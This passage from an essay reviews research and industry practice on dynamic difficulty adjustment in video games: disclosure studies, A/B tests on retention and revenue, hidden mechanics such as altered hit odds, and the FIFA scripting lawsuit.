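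Disclosed aiming help has been studied since at least 2016, when Depping, Mandryk and colleagues examined it in a multiplayer shooter in *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience*. Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games*, have since reviewed ten experiments with handicaps for players of unequal ability, mostly in shooters and racing games. Handicaps narrowed the gap between players without reducing enjoyment, and weaker players probably enjoyed the games more. Disclosing handicaps did not reduce enjoyment either, contrary to the long-standing assumption that they have to be concealed. In several experiments, players who knew about the handicap felt more competent or closer to flow.

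This review is the broadest evidence that adjustment doesn't need secrecy, and it outweighs any single experiment to the contrary. But it doesn't refute the dance game result, because it covered no dance games and its conclusion is about enjoyment, while the harm in the dance game was to self-esteem and connection. A player can enjoy a match and still think less of herself afterwards. Ten studies are also a small basis for a general rule, especially since none covered fighting games or large team battle games.

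Gordon and colleagues also classified 27 handicaps by which players still experience the normal game. In 18 of them, neither player does. In eight, only the stronger player does, as when the weaker player gets hidden help with aiming, and in one, only the weaker player does. No experiment had tried a handicap that leaves play unchanged for both, such as an adjustment to the final score. Sports commonly use such handicaps openly, so researchers have yet to test the most familiar form of disclosed adjustment. The review also suggests that, at least in contests, a well-chosen fixed handicap may engage players more than a dynamic one that keeps responding to the score.

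Whether a win is still earned after an adjustment may matter as much as whether players can see the adjustment. In a 2024 experiment, eight pairs tried seven balancing mechanics in a prototype and then discussed them. Their responses showed that it mattered to them that a victory be merited, meaning that the balancing didn't cancel out what each player had achieved. A player who wins after the game secretly made her opponent's shots miss has less claim to the victory than one who overcame a visible obstacle, even if she never finds out.

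### Preferring to choose

The same pairs valued having a say in the balancing before and during play. Smeddinck and colleagues found a similar preference among people playing alone. Forty people played a casual game in which they set the difficulty in a menu, set it through a choice built into the game, or left it to automatic adjustment. A second experiment used an adapted version of the commercial game *flOw*. Most players said they preferred to choose the difficulty themselves, and the method affected how much autonomy they felt. But automatic adjustment had no notable effect on the overall experience.

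As with disclosure, what players said they wanted differed from what improved their ratings of the experience, so a developer who looked only at ratings would find little reason to offer a choice. Players weren't necessarily wrong to want one, though. People may want control over a game for the same reason they want control over their schedule, even if they don't expect it to make every hour more pleasant.

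Users' control over difficulty adjustment matters more when a game has a purpose beyond entertainment. Smeddinck (2020), in *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health*, studied movement games for older adults, people with Parkinson's disease and patients with chronic back trouble, whose abilities vary too widely for a menu of three difficulty levels. His thesis supports automatic adaptation in such games if users receive adequate information and can control the system when they want or need to. The adaptation should also preserve their sense of competence and autonomy. Hidden adjustment in these games could do a different kind of harm from making a win less satisfying, because a patient whose exercise has quietly become easier could wrongly conclude that she is recovering.

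### Finding out afterwards

In nearly all of these experiments, players who learned about the adjustment did so before they played. They could take it into account from the start, and some used it to their advantage. A player who finds out later has to reconsider wins she already counts as her own, and she also learns that the developer hid the adjustment from her.

A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, did test disclosure after play. It compared players who knew beforehand that a game had a simple adjustment system with players who didn't. The informed players found the game 15 percent more challenging, whereas being informed had made no difference to perceived challenge in *Nightmares*. Among "achievers", competitive players who care about what they accomplish, 22.6 percent felt that their sense of achievement had diminished when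 they learned of the adjustment after the game.

That share is large enough to matter to a developer, although most achievers didn't report such a loss. It is a poor guide to how players of a commercial game would react. Asking directly about diminished achievement may have prompted some participants to report it. Others had little to lose, because they were new to the game and had no long record of victories in it. Participants also learned of the adjustment from a researcher running an experiment, which is different from learning that a company has hidden it from paying customers.

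The experiments on disclosure before play have similar limits. *Nightmares* lasted about a minute and a half and *Trick or Treat* twenty minutes, and the players in both were in their mid-twenties on average. Most important, the descriptions they heard were neutral or favourable, and the adjustments were meant to match the game to their skill. No player in these experiments was told that a game had become harder to keep them from finishing it, or that it had chosen an opponent to stop someone else from quitting. Players who welcome an adjustment made for their benefit might well object if the company used the same software for its own benefit.

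In 2015, Denisova and Cairns suggested that players might become aware of an adjustment over repeated play and feel "short changed" by it. Their later experiments showed that people can welcome an adjustment they hear about in advance, but didn't test how players react when they discover one over repeated play. The evidence on that comes mainly from commercial games, whose players have sometimes discovered or suspected adjustments after months of play.

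## Field experiments in commercial games

Laboratory experiments can show how players feel during twenty minutes with an adjusted game, but not whether they return the next week or spend money. Game companies can measure both with a field experiment, also called an A/B test, in which a random part of a live game's players get a changed version and the rest keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between two large groups is almost certainly due to the change. The quitting records behind the mathematical models don't have this advantage.

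### Easier puzzles for players about to leave

Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed a test in which a mobile game company made puzzles easier for players who seemed about to leave. The company designed and ran the test, and the researchers followed about 330,000 players for twelve weeks.

The game is a match-three puzzle like *Candy Crush Saga*, with levels in a fixed order. Players lose one of five lives each time they fail a level, and regain one every half hour. A "gate" blocks their progress for five days after level 40 and every twenty levels after that. Players start with some free coins and can buy more with real money. They can spend coins on new lives, on "extras" that make a level easier, or on passing a gate immediately, which costs about a dollar. The company also earns money from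 advertisements between rounds.

The company expected an easier game to reduce its revenue. Its records seemed to support this, because players were more likely to spend money on harder levels (a correlation of 0.55 across the first hundred levels). But a larger share of the players who reached harder levels also quit (a correlation of 0.88), and the correlations can't show which effect would be larger if the company changed the difficulty.

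Players entered the test if they had passed level 20 and had played fewer than twenty rounds in the past week. At least half of them had been away for seven days or more. The company assigned 42 percent to the adjustment and left the others at normal difficulty. Every midnight, the software counted each treated player's rounds over the previous seven days and used the count to set the next day's boards. For players just under twenty rounds, it made neighbouring pieces 20 percent more likely to share a colour. For those who had played five rounds or fewer, it made them twice as likely to. Both groups also got more special pieces.

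The system therefore responded to inactivity rather than failure. It gave the easiest boards to a skilled player returning from a holiday and no help to a struggling player who played twenty rounds a week.

Ascarza and colleagues based their main comparisons on each player's first day in the test. From the second day on, a treated player's difficulty depended partly on how much she had played in response to the first day's treatment.

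| First day of the test | Normal difficulty | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per player | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels passed per player | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Players who returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Chance of using an extra in a round | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Chance of spending real money in a round | 0.13% | 0.13% |
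| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Retention rose by a modest two to three percentage points, but the difference in total play grew over time. After thirty days, treated players had, on average, played on one more day than the others, played ten more rounds, and reached level 44 instead of 42. Ascarza and colleagues describe this as about 20 percent more engagement.

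### Why spending fell per round and rose in total

An easier level gives players less reason to buy help. Players were 11 percent less likely to use an extra in any given round, but they played 22 percent more rounds. Their total use of extras should therefore have risen by about 9 percent (0.89 × 1.22 ≈ 1.09), and the measured rise was 8 percent.

The chance of a real-money purchase in any one round did not measurably change, so the fall in purchases per round that Ascarza and colleagues emphasize applies to extras and coins. On the first day, players made real-money purchases in 21 percent more rounds, about the same as the increase in rounds played.

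The easier game also shifted spending from extras to gates. Among players stopped at a gate, the share of rounds in which they spent coins to pass it rose from 0.55 to 0.63 percent, and the share in which they spent real money to do so rose from 0.11 to 0.12 percent. Ascarza and colleagues explain the rise by saying that players who have just passed several levels quickly are keener to continue. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than the others because easier boards brought more people to the gates, and the treated players who got there may have differed in skill or patience from the untreated ones.

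Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the company earned 7 or 8 cents more per player over thirty days (they give both figures), about four fifths of it from purchases and the rest from advertising. At their average of $4.21 per purchase, that is roughly one extra purchase for every seventy players. They give the advertising income as 1.40 cents a round, which must be a slip, because ten extra rounds would then have brought in 14 cents, more than the whole gain. In a footnote, they assume $7 per thousand advertisements and one advertisement every five rounds, which makes 0.14 cents a round and fits the total.

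In its summary of the study, Columbia Business School misreported shares of the extra revenue as growth rates, saying that advertising revenue rose by 21 percent and purchase revenue by as much as 79 percent. The school also said the adjustment increased players' enjoyment, which the experiment didn't measure.

The players whose play increased most were not the ones whose spending increased most. People who had been stuck on a level for many rounds increased their play more than average, but their spending rose no more than average except at gates. People who had spent money before level 20 increased their play no more than others, yet brought in more than twice the average extra revenue. If the company could help only some players, it would choose the stuck players if it wanted to get people past a difficult stretch, and the earlier spenders if it wanted to earn more.

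Ascarza and colleagues found no group of players who quit because of the easier boards. But the test included only people who weren't playing much, and players who want a challenge might react differently. They also leave open what happens when the difficulty returns to normal. Players used to easy boards may not have developed the skill they then need.

### More play with no measurable change in revenue

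EA tested the system of Xue, Wu and colleagues against boards chosen at random. The system chose boards to maximize the number of rounds played. The test began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. EA gave the system to 10 percent of players at first, then 40 percent, and finally 70 percent.

Xue and colleagues report that players who received difficulty adjustment played 4.4 to 7.9 percent more rounds a day, depending on the phase and the type of phone. The gain of "up to 9%" in their abstract refers to playing time on Android phones in the second phase. The increase was smallest in the first phase, when EA had little data for estimating quitting rates. It held steady for more than three months in the third phase.

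The difference in purchase revenue was not statistically significant. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mainly kept players who were likely to leave, and that such players seldom spend. EA's test may also have missed a small effect. A gain like the one in the puzzle test, one purchase for every seventy players, is easy to miss, and EA published no revenue figures that would rule out a small gain or loss.

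Together, the two tests count against the idea that helping players must cost a free game money. They don't show that making a game harder never increases revenue, because the puzzle company only lowered the difficulty and EA's system was designed to maximize rounds played rather than sales.

The mobile game company Playtika tested two ways of adjusting difficulty, with no group left unadjusted. In an eight-day mini game inside a larger one, about 800,000 players received points targets set by rules that staff had refined over several years, and about 200,000 received targets set by a machine-learning system. According to *DL-DDA* (2021), completion rates varied much less with the machine-learned targets. This is good evidence that software can set difficulty more accurately than hand-written rules, but it doesn't show whether either method made players better off.

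### Looser and tighter matching in Call of Duty

In games that match players against each other, unlike in puzzle games, a company can make play easier for some people only by making it harder for others. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), a white paper from the publisher of the shooter series *Call of Duty*, reports several tests of this trade-off.

The series' matchmaking software prioritizes a good connection and a short wait. It also uses skill, measured by how well players perform against the others in their matches. It limits the gap between a group's average skill and the average of the match it joins, and the gap between the best and worst players in a match. Both limits loosen the longer a player waits.

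In early 2024, Activision loosened these limits for half the players of *Modern Warfare III* in North America. After a month, it divided the players into ten equal groups by skill and compared each group with the same skill group under the usual matching.

| Outcome | Effect of looser skill matching |
|---|---|
| Returning within 14 days | Down for 90% of players, up for the top 10% |
| Quitting during a match | Up for 80% of players, with a meaningful fall only for the top 10% |
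| Team matches won by more than 30 points | Up at every skill level |
| Kills per minute | Down for the bottom 20–30%, unchanged for the next 60%, up for the top 10% |

Some press reports misread the first result as a 90 percent fall in returning players. The 90 percent is the share of the skill range in which fewer players came back. Activision's announcement on the Call of Duty website made this mistake easy to make by saying that 90 percent of players in the test group "did not return at a higher rate than the control group", which is awkwardly worded. According to the white paper, the effect may appear small but would compound.

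The argument for compounding is that as the weakest players leave, those just above them become the weakest, start losing more and leave in turn. Eventually even today's top players would be average. The simple model of Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei contains a similar chain of departures. An earlier Activision test supports the first step. In *Modern Warfare* (2019), the company protected only the bottom quarter of players and loosened matching for everyone else. Within two weeks, fewer people were playing, more were quitting matches and total playing time had fallen. But a test lasting a month can't confirm Activision's prediction that removing skill from matchmaking altogether would rapidly shrink the player base within a few months.

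Two features of the 2024 test make its results less exact. Friends randomly assigned to different groups could still play together, so some players experienced both systems, which would tend to reduce the measured difference between the groups. Activision also sorted players by their average skill during the test rather than before it. If looser matching changed some ratings or made some players leave early, a given tenth of the test group may not be fully comparable with the same tenth of the control group. Neither problem seems likely to reverse a pattern so consistent across skill levels.

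Activision also tried the opposite change, tighter skill matching, in *Modern Warfare III*. Ninety percent of players quit fewer matches, and low-skill players scored more kills and points. High-skill players were worse off, which the white paper describes only as "negative impacts". Activision did not adopt the change, saying it wanted a balance.

Tighter matching would have reduced quitting for the largest number of people, so the decision shows that the company also considered how much the best players should give up for everyone else. An experiment can measure what each group gains and loses, but it can't determine how much weight each group should get.

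Part of this conflict is unavoidable because someone has to finish in the lower half of every match. Activision compared two *Call of Duty* games and found that players in the bottom tenth by skill finished in the lower half of a team match almost 90 percent of the time with loose matchmaking and about 75 percent of the time with tighter matchmaking. When weaker players finish there less often, other players finish there more often.

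### Retention as a stand-in for enjoyment

Activision acknowledges that it has no direct measure of fun. It relies on how long people keep playing, how often they quit, how matches turn out and how players answer surveys. It defends these measures by noting that players report less fun when quit rates are higher and when matches are lopsided. Retention is also some evidence even without the surveys, because playing is voluntary and a person who keeps coming back presumably expects to get something out of it.

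But a measure that tracks enjoyment now may stop tracking it once a company changes the game to improve the measure. A harsh penalty for leaving early, for instance, would reduce quitting without making any match more fun.

In a laboratory experiment with 221 players, Robb and Zhang (2022) found that difficulty adjustment improved performance but did not raise measured enjoyment or flow. This doesn't contradict the field results, because players may stay longer with a game that lets them progress even if they don't enjoy each round more. But it does make inferring enjoyment from extra play, as Columbia's summary did, risky.

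The puzzle test also leaves open whether extra play is good for the player. The company selected people who had begun to play less. Some were probably stuck and glad to make progress again, while others may have had enough of the game and found better things to do. The software treated both groups as customers at risk of leaving. The ten extra rounds took about twenty minutes a month, at an average of two minutes each. That is hardly a serious harm, but the experiment can't show whether players considered the time well spent.

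Companies could reduce this uncertainty by asking random samples from both groups the same questions. Activision surveys its players, but its account of the 2024 test included no answers from the two groups. It later published satisfaction figures from a comparison that wasn't randomized. In *Black Ops 7* (2025), most playlists gave skill little weight in matchmaking, but players could choose one with stricter matching. Pure Xbox's *Skill-Based Matchmaking Is Becoming More Prominent Again In Black Ops 7 Multiplayer* (2025) reports that the developer soon made the stricter option more prominent because of "increased engagement".

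In August 2026, the *Call of Duty* team published figures for "80% of players", which Insider Gaming's *Modern Warfare 4 Beta Matchmaking Will Use ‘New System’* reproduces. Compared with stricter matchmaking, open matchmaking had 32.7 percent higher quit rates and 59.2 percent more "Not Fun" ratings. These ratings measure satisfaction more directly than anything in the 2024 results. But players chose their own playlists, so those in the open ones may have differed in temperament, map preferences or whom they played with. The figures also leave out a fifth of players, and "59.2 percent more" could mean a rise from 2 percent of ratings to 3 or from 30 to 48.

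The team later reported that the most competitive players left one match in three in an open playlist devoted to a single popular map. This seems to conflict with the 2024 randomized test, in which the top tenth of players quit less often under looser matching. Because players chose which playlist to join, we can't rule out that the map or the kind of player it attracts explains the difference.

### What companies publish and what players know

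Companies decide which of these experiments become public. EA employees wrote the paper on EA's system, and Activision published its white paper to explain a practice that many of its players disliked. Ascarza and colleagues are independent academics, but they didn't design the test they studied. The spending figures they received were disguised, and they are not allowed to share the data. When Activision introduced another matchmaking system in July 2026, it described the improvements in a few general phrases. In *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system*, Mahmoud wished for a full document with the specifics.

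This selection probably makes the industry's practice look kinder to players than it is. A company that found it could sell more extras by making levels slightly harder would have a commercial reason to do so and a strong reason not to announce it. The published tests therefore show that adjustment can both help players progress and make the company money, but not how often companies use it that way.

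The tests also measured the effects of hidden adjustment only. Players did not know that their boards had become easier or that the company had assigned them to looser matchmaking, and the same changes might have different effects if they knew. In the puzzle game, a player who learned that a week's absence brought the easiest boards could stay away on purpose, much as some laboratory players tried to exploit the adaptive timer in *Nightmares*.

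None of these companies reported asking players who learned of the adjustment what they thought of it. A company could measure their reactions by telling a random part of the treated group afterwards, then comparing those players' later play and survey answers with those of treated players who weren't told. But the players who were told would probably tell the others, making it hard to keep the groups separate.

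## What game designers have hidden, and their reasons

Game designers hid adjustments from players long before companies could run field experiments. Some have since explained what they did and why in talks, interviews and blog posts.

### Help, pacing and catching up

Jason Rubin, who co-founded Naughty Dog with Andy Gavin, described the hidden help in the studio's platform game *Crash Bandicoot* (1996) in a series on Gavin's blog. Naughty Dog announced the series in *Making Crash Bandicoot by Andy Gavin and Jason Rubin* (2011). The game made players earn the right to continue after losing their lives. Rubin came to see this as a major mistake, because it punished players who needed more lives and bored those who didn't. To fix this, the studio helped players who kept dying. It gave them a protective mask at the start of the next attempt, or slowed the boulder chasing them a little after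 each death. After too many deaths, it turned a fruit crate into a checkpoint.

The studio wanted to help weaker players without changing the game for better ones. Rubin writes that everyone eventually succeeded at *Crash* and that players never realized they were all playing slightly different games. He gives no figures for either claim, and he was recalling his own hit fifteen years later. His account is good evidence of what the studio did and why, but not of how well it worked.

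Gavin also changed the difficulty by region. Sony's European staff asked for a harder game because European players supposedly liked a challenge, so he removed some continue points from their version, while Japanese players got extra ones. These changes were also hidden, but they were based on guesses about a region's players rather than on how each person played. After the first game, Naughty Dog stopped accepting the claim about European players.

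*Resident Evil 4* (2005), a horror game, is a standard example of hidden adjustment, though the accounts here are second-hand. *Artefact Development Report* (2026), a student's project report, describes how the game combines several variables into a score that places the player in one of 11 ranks. Baranowski writes in *Games You Didn't Know Featured Dynamic Difficulty* that the game never notifies players that it has become easier or harder.

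*The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, by Michael Booth, describes software called the AI Director that adjusts the rhythm of a game. In *Left 4 Dead* (2008), four cooperating players fight through crowds of zombies. The Director estimates each player's "emotional intensity". The estimate rises when she takes damage or a zombie dies close to her, and falls over time unless zombies are attacking her. The Director sends enemies until the highest of the four estimates crosses a threshold, continues for three to five seconds, and then stops sending new ones. Once the fighting dies down, the team gets 30 to 45 seconds of quiet, or less if it moves quickly towards the next safe room. The most powerful enemies are exempt from this adjustment, because leaving them out would have disturbed the overall pacing too much.

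The publisher, Valve, didn't keep the Director secret. Valve designer Kim Swift discussed it in Game Developer's *Valve's Swift on Left 4 Dead 2's Production, AI Boost*. Players could know it existed without knowing when the next crowd would arrive.

Racing games often have catch-up rules that depend on the gap between cars. Designers use the term rubber banding for these too, but here it means that trailing cars close on the leader as if joined by elastic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone drives at 50 metres a second and that computer-controlled rivals get 5 percent more speed for every 100 metres they trail. A rival 200 metres behind the player gains 5 metres a second at first, and less as it gets closer, so the gap halves about every 28 seconds. After two minutes, the player's lead is only 10 metres, and she has lost almost all the advantage she gained by driving well early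 in the race.

Wawro (2018) reports in *Appreciating the magic (and power) of hidden game mechanics* that the designer Jennifer Scheurle defends rubber banding in games like *Mario Kart*. She accepts that it can frustrate players who think their opponents have an unfair advantage, but argues that it makes races more dramatic by keeping the drivers together. Rubber banding is hard to hide, since players can see the cars they passed catching up.

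### False odds

Other designers have changed the odds without changing what the player sees. Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology* describes how Meier, the creator of *Civilization*, did this for battles in *Civilization Revolution*. The game showed both units' strengths before a battle. An attacker rated 1.5 against a defender rated 0.5 should lose one battle in four, but testers expected to win every time, so Meier raised their chances. Testers accepted some losses at 2 to 1, yet expected to win at 20 to 10, the same ratio. Meier also made outcomes depend on earlier battles, so that players wouldn't lose too many 2-to-1 battles in a row and quit in frustration.

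In his 2010 keynote, Sid Meier said that players gladly credit a win to their own brilliant play but suspect the computer when chance goes against them (*Sid Meier's Lessons on Gamer Psychology*, Game Developer).

The strategy series *Fire Emblem* displays the chance of a hit before an attack. In the early games this was the real chance, according to Fire Emblem Wiki's *True hit*. From *The Binding Blade* (2002) onwards, the games have usually drawn two random numbers instead of one and compared their average with the displayed figure.

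When the displayed chance is 70 percent, the attack hits if the average of two random whole numbers from 0 to 99 is below 70, which means their sum is below 140. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 1,770 add up to 140 or more, so the attack misses 17.7 percent of the time and hits 82.3 percent of the time. Averages cluster around the middle, which makes high chances higher and low chances lower than displayed.

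| Displayed chance of a hit | Real chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 18.3% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 82.3% |
| 90% | 98.1% |

The rule is the same for both sides, but it favours the player because her units usually have high chances of hitting and her enemies have low ones. These details come from fans, and the developer's reasons are inferred. Diplograph's *Lie About Probability for Consistency or Vibes* suggests the rule makes attacks feel more consistent and limits frustration.

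In *Jake Solomon explains the careful use of randomness in XCOM 2*, the lead designer of *XCOM 2* (2016), a tactical game about fighting aliens, says that players regard an 85 percent chance as nearly certain, so the lower difficulty settings often make it closer to 95 percent. According to UFOpaedia's *Difficulty (XCOM2)*, this help shrinks as the difficulty rises and disappears on the highest setting.

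On the second-highest setting, the game helps players only after bad luck. Giant Bomb's *XCOM 2 Is (Un)Fair*, a player's analysis, reports that each miss adds 15 percentage points to the chance of hitting with later shots above 50 percent. At the displayed odds, three 60 percent shots would all miss 6.4 percent of the time. With the bonus, the chance of hitting rises to 75 percent after one miss and 90 percent after two, so all three miss only 1 percent of the time.

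The makers of *Dispatch*, a superhero comedy in which the player assigns heroes to jobs, followed XCOM's example and altered the odds. They explained their rule at a conference, and PC Gamer reported it in *Just like XCOM, superhero comedy Dispatch cheats random percentages of success*. The first three jobs with a displayed chance of success above 76 percent succeeded automatically. The real odds then applied to such jobs until the player failed one, after which the next three succeeded automatically again. The game also raised any chance between 1 and 14 percent to 15 percent.

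If every job showed 80 percent, the player would repeat a cycle of three automatic wins and then, on average, five jobs at the real odds, the last of which fails. The player would fail one job in eight instead of one in five, and never two in a row. The directors said people found the game fair, if a bit easy at times.

Players don't always give developers credit for hidden help of this kind. PC Gamer recalls that some XCOM players who missed a 95 percent shot were sure the game was cheating, although the series adjusted the odds in their favour.

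### Scheurle's collection

In September 2017, Scheurle asked on Twitter for "brilliant mechanics in games that are hidden from the player", according to the summary of her later talk, *Good Game Design is like a Magic Trick*. Developers sent her a great many examples, but because she had asked for brilliant ones, the replies were successes and can't show how often hidden mechanics failed or annoyed people.

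A designer on *Shadow of Mordor* secretly gave health back to enemies to make duels last longer. Kotaku reports that the team instead chose less intrusive methods for the final game, such as introductions and cinematic flourishes, and comments that players who noticed the original trick might have felt cheated.

Many of the tricks weren't DDA, because they applied to players of every skill level. Ken Levine, the creator of *BioShock*, wrote that an enemy's first shot always missed, though he thought, but wasn't certain, that the rule had been fully implemented. Another *BioShock* designer, Paul Hellquist, said that a player about to lose her last point of health became invulnerable for a second or two. Game Developer's *Tricks of the trade* quotes both.

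Other hidden mechanics responded to how someone was playing. According to PC Gamer's *Developers share their hidden mechanics on Twitter*, distractions such as an alarm clock in the bomb-defusing game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes* depend on how well the players are doing, which makes last-second escapes more likely. *BioShock* gave players more of the supplies they lacked and fewer of those they had plenty of. Wawro reports that it often gave them money instead, to steer them towards the vending machines.

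Developers disagreed about whether to reveal any of this. In Prima Games' *ArenaNet Dev Opens Up On the More Challenging Aspects of Game Design*, Scheurle says that many of her colleagues would prefer less openness and that she thinks they are wrong. She acknowledges that many players felt betrayed by the thread, and she thinks this was because they had believed games were faithful simulations. She expects that explaining the craft will make people love games more. Kotaku's article takes the other side, comparing games to magic tricks, which are rarely better once you know the secret.

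Some hidden tricks still work when players know about them. Many platform games let a player jump for a moment after she has run off a ledge. *Crash Bandicoot*'s producer, Mark Cerny, asked for a frame or two of this leeway, and designers now discuss it openly as "coyote time", after the cartoon character who hangs in the air before falling. Players can know about it without spoiling the effect, because it compensates for slow reactions whatever they believe.

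*Hellblade: Senua's Sacrifice* (2017) falsely warned players that too many deaths would erase their saved progress. Kotaku's writer found that the threat turned fairly easy fights into an anxious struggle for survival. This effect depended entirely on players believing the warning, and could hardly have lasted once they knew the truth.

### Changing the challenge and misstating a fact

The *Hellblade* warning depends more on secrecy than *Crash*'s boulder does, and it also gives players a false statement to rely on. The *Crash* player may wrongly conclude that she has improved, but nobody told her how fast the boulder would roll. A false hit chance is another such statement, which players use to choose what to do.

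Showing players odds that differ from the real ones can lead someone who does the arithmetic correctly to choose the weaker attack. Suppose a *Fire Emblem* player can make an attack that does 10 damage with a displayed chance of 70 percent, or one that does 8 damage with a displayed chance of 90 percent. The second attack averages more damage by the displayed odds (7.2 against 7.0), but the first averages more by the real odds (8.2 against 7.8).

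The racing game *Hi Octane* (1995) displayed different statistics for vehicles that all handled identically, as Wawro reports from Scheurle's talk. The health bars in *Assassin's Creed* and *Doom* are a milder misstatement. The last part of the bar is worth more health than it appears to be, so a player who retreats to save her life may have had more health left than she thought.

*Ludic Unreliability and Deceptive Game Design* (Gualeni and Van de Mosselaer, 2021) defines deceptive design more broadly, as deliberately trying to mislead players about what the designers intend. By that definition, a designer can deceive players without showing them anything false. Misstated facts are still worth discussing separately, because a developer can correct them without giving up the difficulty adjustment.

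Designers have several honest alternatives. They can display the real chance, or remove chance, as Solomon did in his next game, *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, where every attack hits. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Firaxis' Jake Solomon says even he gets frustrated* reports that missing shots in XCOM had come to infuriate him too. LT-maker's *Difficulty Modes Editor*, part of the manual for a fan-made game engine, describes a system in which every attack hits but does its usual damage multiplied by the displayed chance. An attack worth 10 damage at 70 percent always does 7, which is the average the player would expect from the display. A commenter in the forum discussion *Misrepresenting probability in digital games* asked for an option to turn faked randomness off, or at least an open admission that it was there.

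### Why hide it?

Meier's keynote suggests that one reason designers hide help is to avoid insulting players. He wants players to feel above average, and a player would learn that she isn't from a message announcing easier enemies after five deaths. Designers can also avoid insulting her by hiding only the reason for the help. In *Crash*, she can see the protective mask but isn't told why she received it.

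The fighting game *God Hand* (2006) shows players its difficulty adjustment. An on-screen gauge rises when the player fights well and falls when she takes hits, and enemies become more dangerous at each level of the gauge, up to the highest, "Die". The gauge makes a harder game a mark of success, but it also shows her when the game has become easier.

*fl0w* (2006) lets players decide for themselves what difficulty they can handle, instead of assessing them. The player guides a small creature through layers of water and chooses, by what it eats, when to dive to more dangerous layers or return to safer ones. This works best when changing the difficulty can be an ordinary move in the game, which would be harder to arrange during a scripted chase.

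How a rule is presented can also matter more than whether it is hidden. Alongside Meier's story, Shacknews recounts one from Rob Pardo of Blizzard about a rule in *World of Warcraft* meant to discourage very long sessions. In the test version, players earned experience at the full rate for a while and then at half the rate, and they hated it. Pardo changed the rates to 200 and 100 percent and doubled the experience needed for each level. Players progressed exactly as fast as before, but they loved the new system. They knew about the changing rate in both versions, so the new presentation made them more satisfied without hiding the rule or changing its effect on their progress.

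Exploitation by players is a more practical worry. Booth found that players memorize the location of every enemy and supply, settle on the best strategy, and stop cooperating so they can race through the level. Using several fixed arrangements didn't help, because players learned them all. His solution was controlled randomness. Crowds of zombies arrive at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds on normal difficulty, usually from behind. A player who learns this range from Booth's slides still can't predict exactly when the next crowd will arrive, so the rule can be public and still work.

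That solution wouldn't work for the rule in *Dispatch*. If players knew that 77 percent meant a certain win, they would have no reason to look for a team with a 95 percent chance while the automatic wins lasted. Keeping the rule secret gives players a reason to choose between the two teams, but it makes them work for an advantage that doesn't exist. In a single-player game, deliberate exploitation is also mostly the player's own business. Someone who dies on purpose to slow *Crash*'s boulder gets an easier game, which a difficulty menu would have given her immediately.

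The last reason designers hide help is to make a win feel earned. Hiding it preserves that feeling until players find out, but it doesn't make the win any more their own. Nick Herman, one of *Dispatch*'s directors, acknowledged this when he said that XCOM's boosted odds "felt fair, even if it was unearned". His team switched off all the hidden help in the final episode to make the game feel much harder, so players who succeeded there did so without boosted odds.

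The player learned from the earlier episodes how often an 80 percent job fails, and what she learned was wrong. The same happens to someone who moves from *XCOM 2*'s easiest setting to its hardest, where a displayed 85 percent chance is accurate. Her experience gives her good reason to think the harder game is cheating. *God Hand*, by contrast, shows its difficulty level on the screen, so a player who wins a fight at the highest level can see that the game hadn't been made easier for her.

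## Player backlash, lawsuits and gambling rules

Few games show their adjustments as openly as *God Hand*. Most players have only their own results and what the company tells them to go on, which has led to some bitter disputes. FIFA players accused Electronic Arts of using an adjustment that nobody has shown to exist. *Call of Duty* players are still arguing about matchmaking that Activision has described publicly. Papaya Gaming customers who paid to enter tournaments correctly suspected that some of their opponents weren't human.

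### EA and the scripted match

In the Ultimate Team mode of EA's football series FIFA, people build a side from footballers with listed ratings and play against others online. They can pay for Player Packs, which contain randomly selected footballers. Some came to believe that matches were scripted, with software secretly helping one side or hindering the other. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, the game's creative director answered a detailed Reddit post on the subject in 2017. He said that chance played some part in what happened on the pitch, but that there "absolutely isn't" a system that reacts to how someone is performing.

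A losing streak that happens by chance can look like scripting. A player who wins half her matches, each independent of the last, has about a 55 percent chance of losing six in a row at some point in a hundred matches. Sid Meier had noticed that players suspect the computer when they have bad luck. EA's patent and its adjustment of a mobile puzzle game also showed that the company had the technology and was interested in using it.

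In November 2020, three players brought a class action against EA, alleging that it made the game's footballers perform below their listed abilities so that people would think their teams were weak and buy more packs. If true, this would have been worse than a hidden change in difficulty, because buyers rely on the ratings to decide what a footballer is worth.

The plaintiffs acknowledged that the technology could make a game easier as well as harder. Advertising Law Updates' *Loot Boxes, Dynamic Difficulty Underpin Class-Action Complaint Against Electronic Arts* suggested that this might defeat the case, since a complaint is hard to win if it admits that the practice increases enjoyment. But that argument treats longer play as enjoyment. A seller could also profit from making games both easier and harder, if losing led a player to buy a pack and an easy win kept that player from giving up.

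The plaintiffs dropped the case in 2021, before any court had ruled on the claims. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* says they did so after the company gave them detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers, and that this confirmed Ultimate Team had no DDA or scripting. EA added that it had never used the patented technology in FIFA, Madden (American football) or NHL (ice hockey), and never would.

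This is fairly good evidence that the suspicion was wrong. The plaintiffs had a financial reason to continue, but they gave up after learning more than ordinary players could. EA also denied the claim so definitely that a later leak contradicting it would have been very expensive for the company.

There is little evidence on whether other players believed EA after 2021. The denial in 2017 hadn't ended the suspicion, since the lawsuit came three years later. Players had reason to remain doubtful. The announcement includes none of the technical information, so they had to accept EA's description of what the plaintiffs saw. People also drop lawsuits because they are expensive or hard to prove. The engineers could vouch only for the games that existed at the time, and the series has a new release every year.

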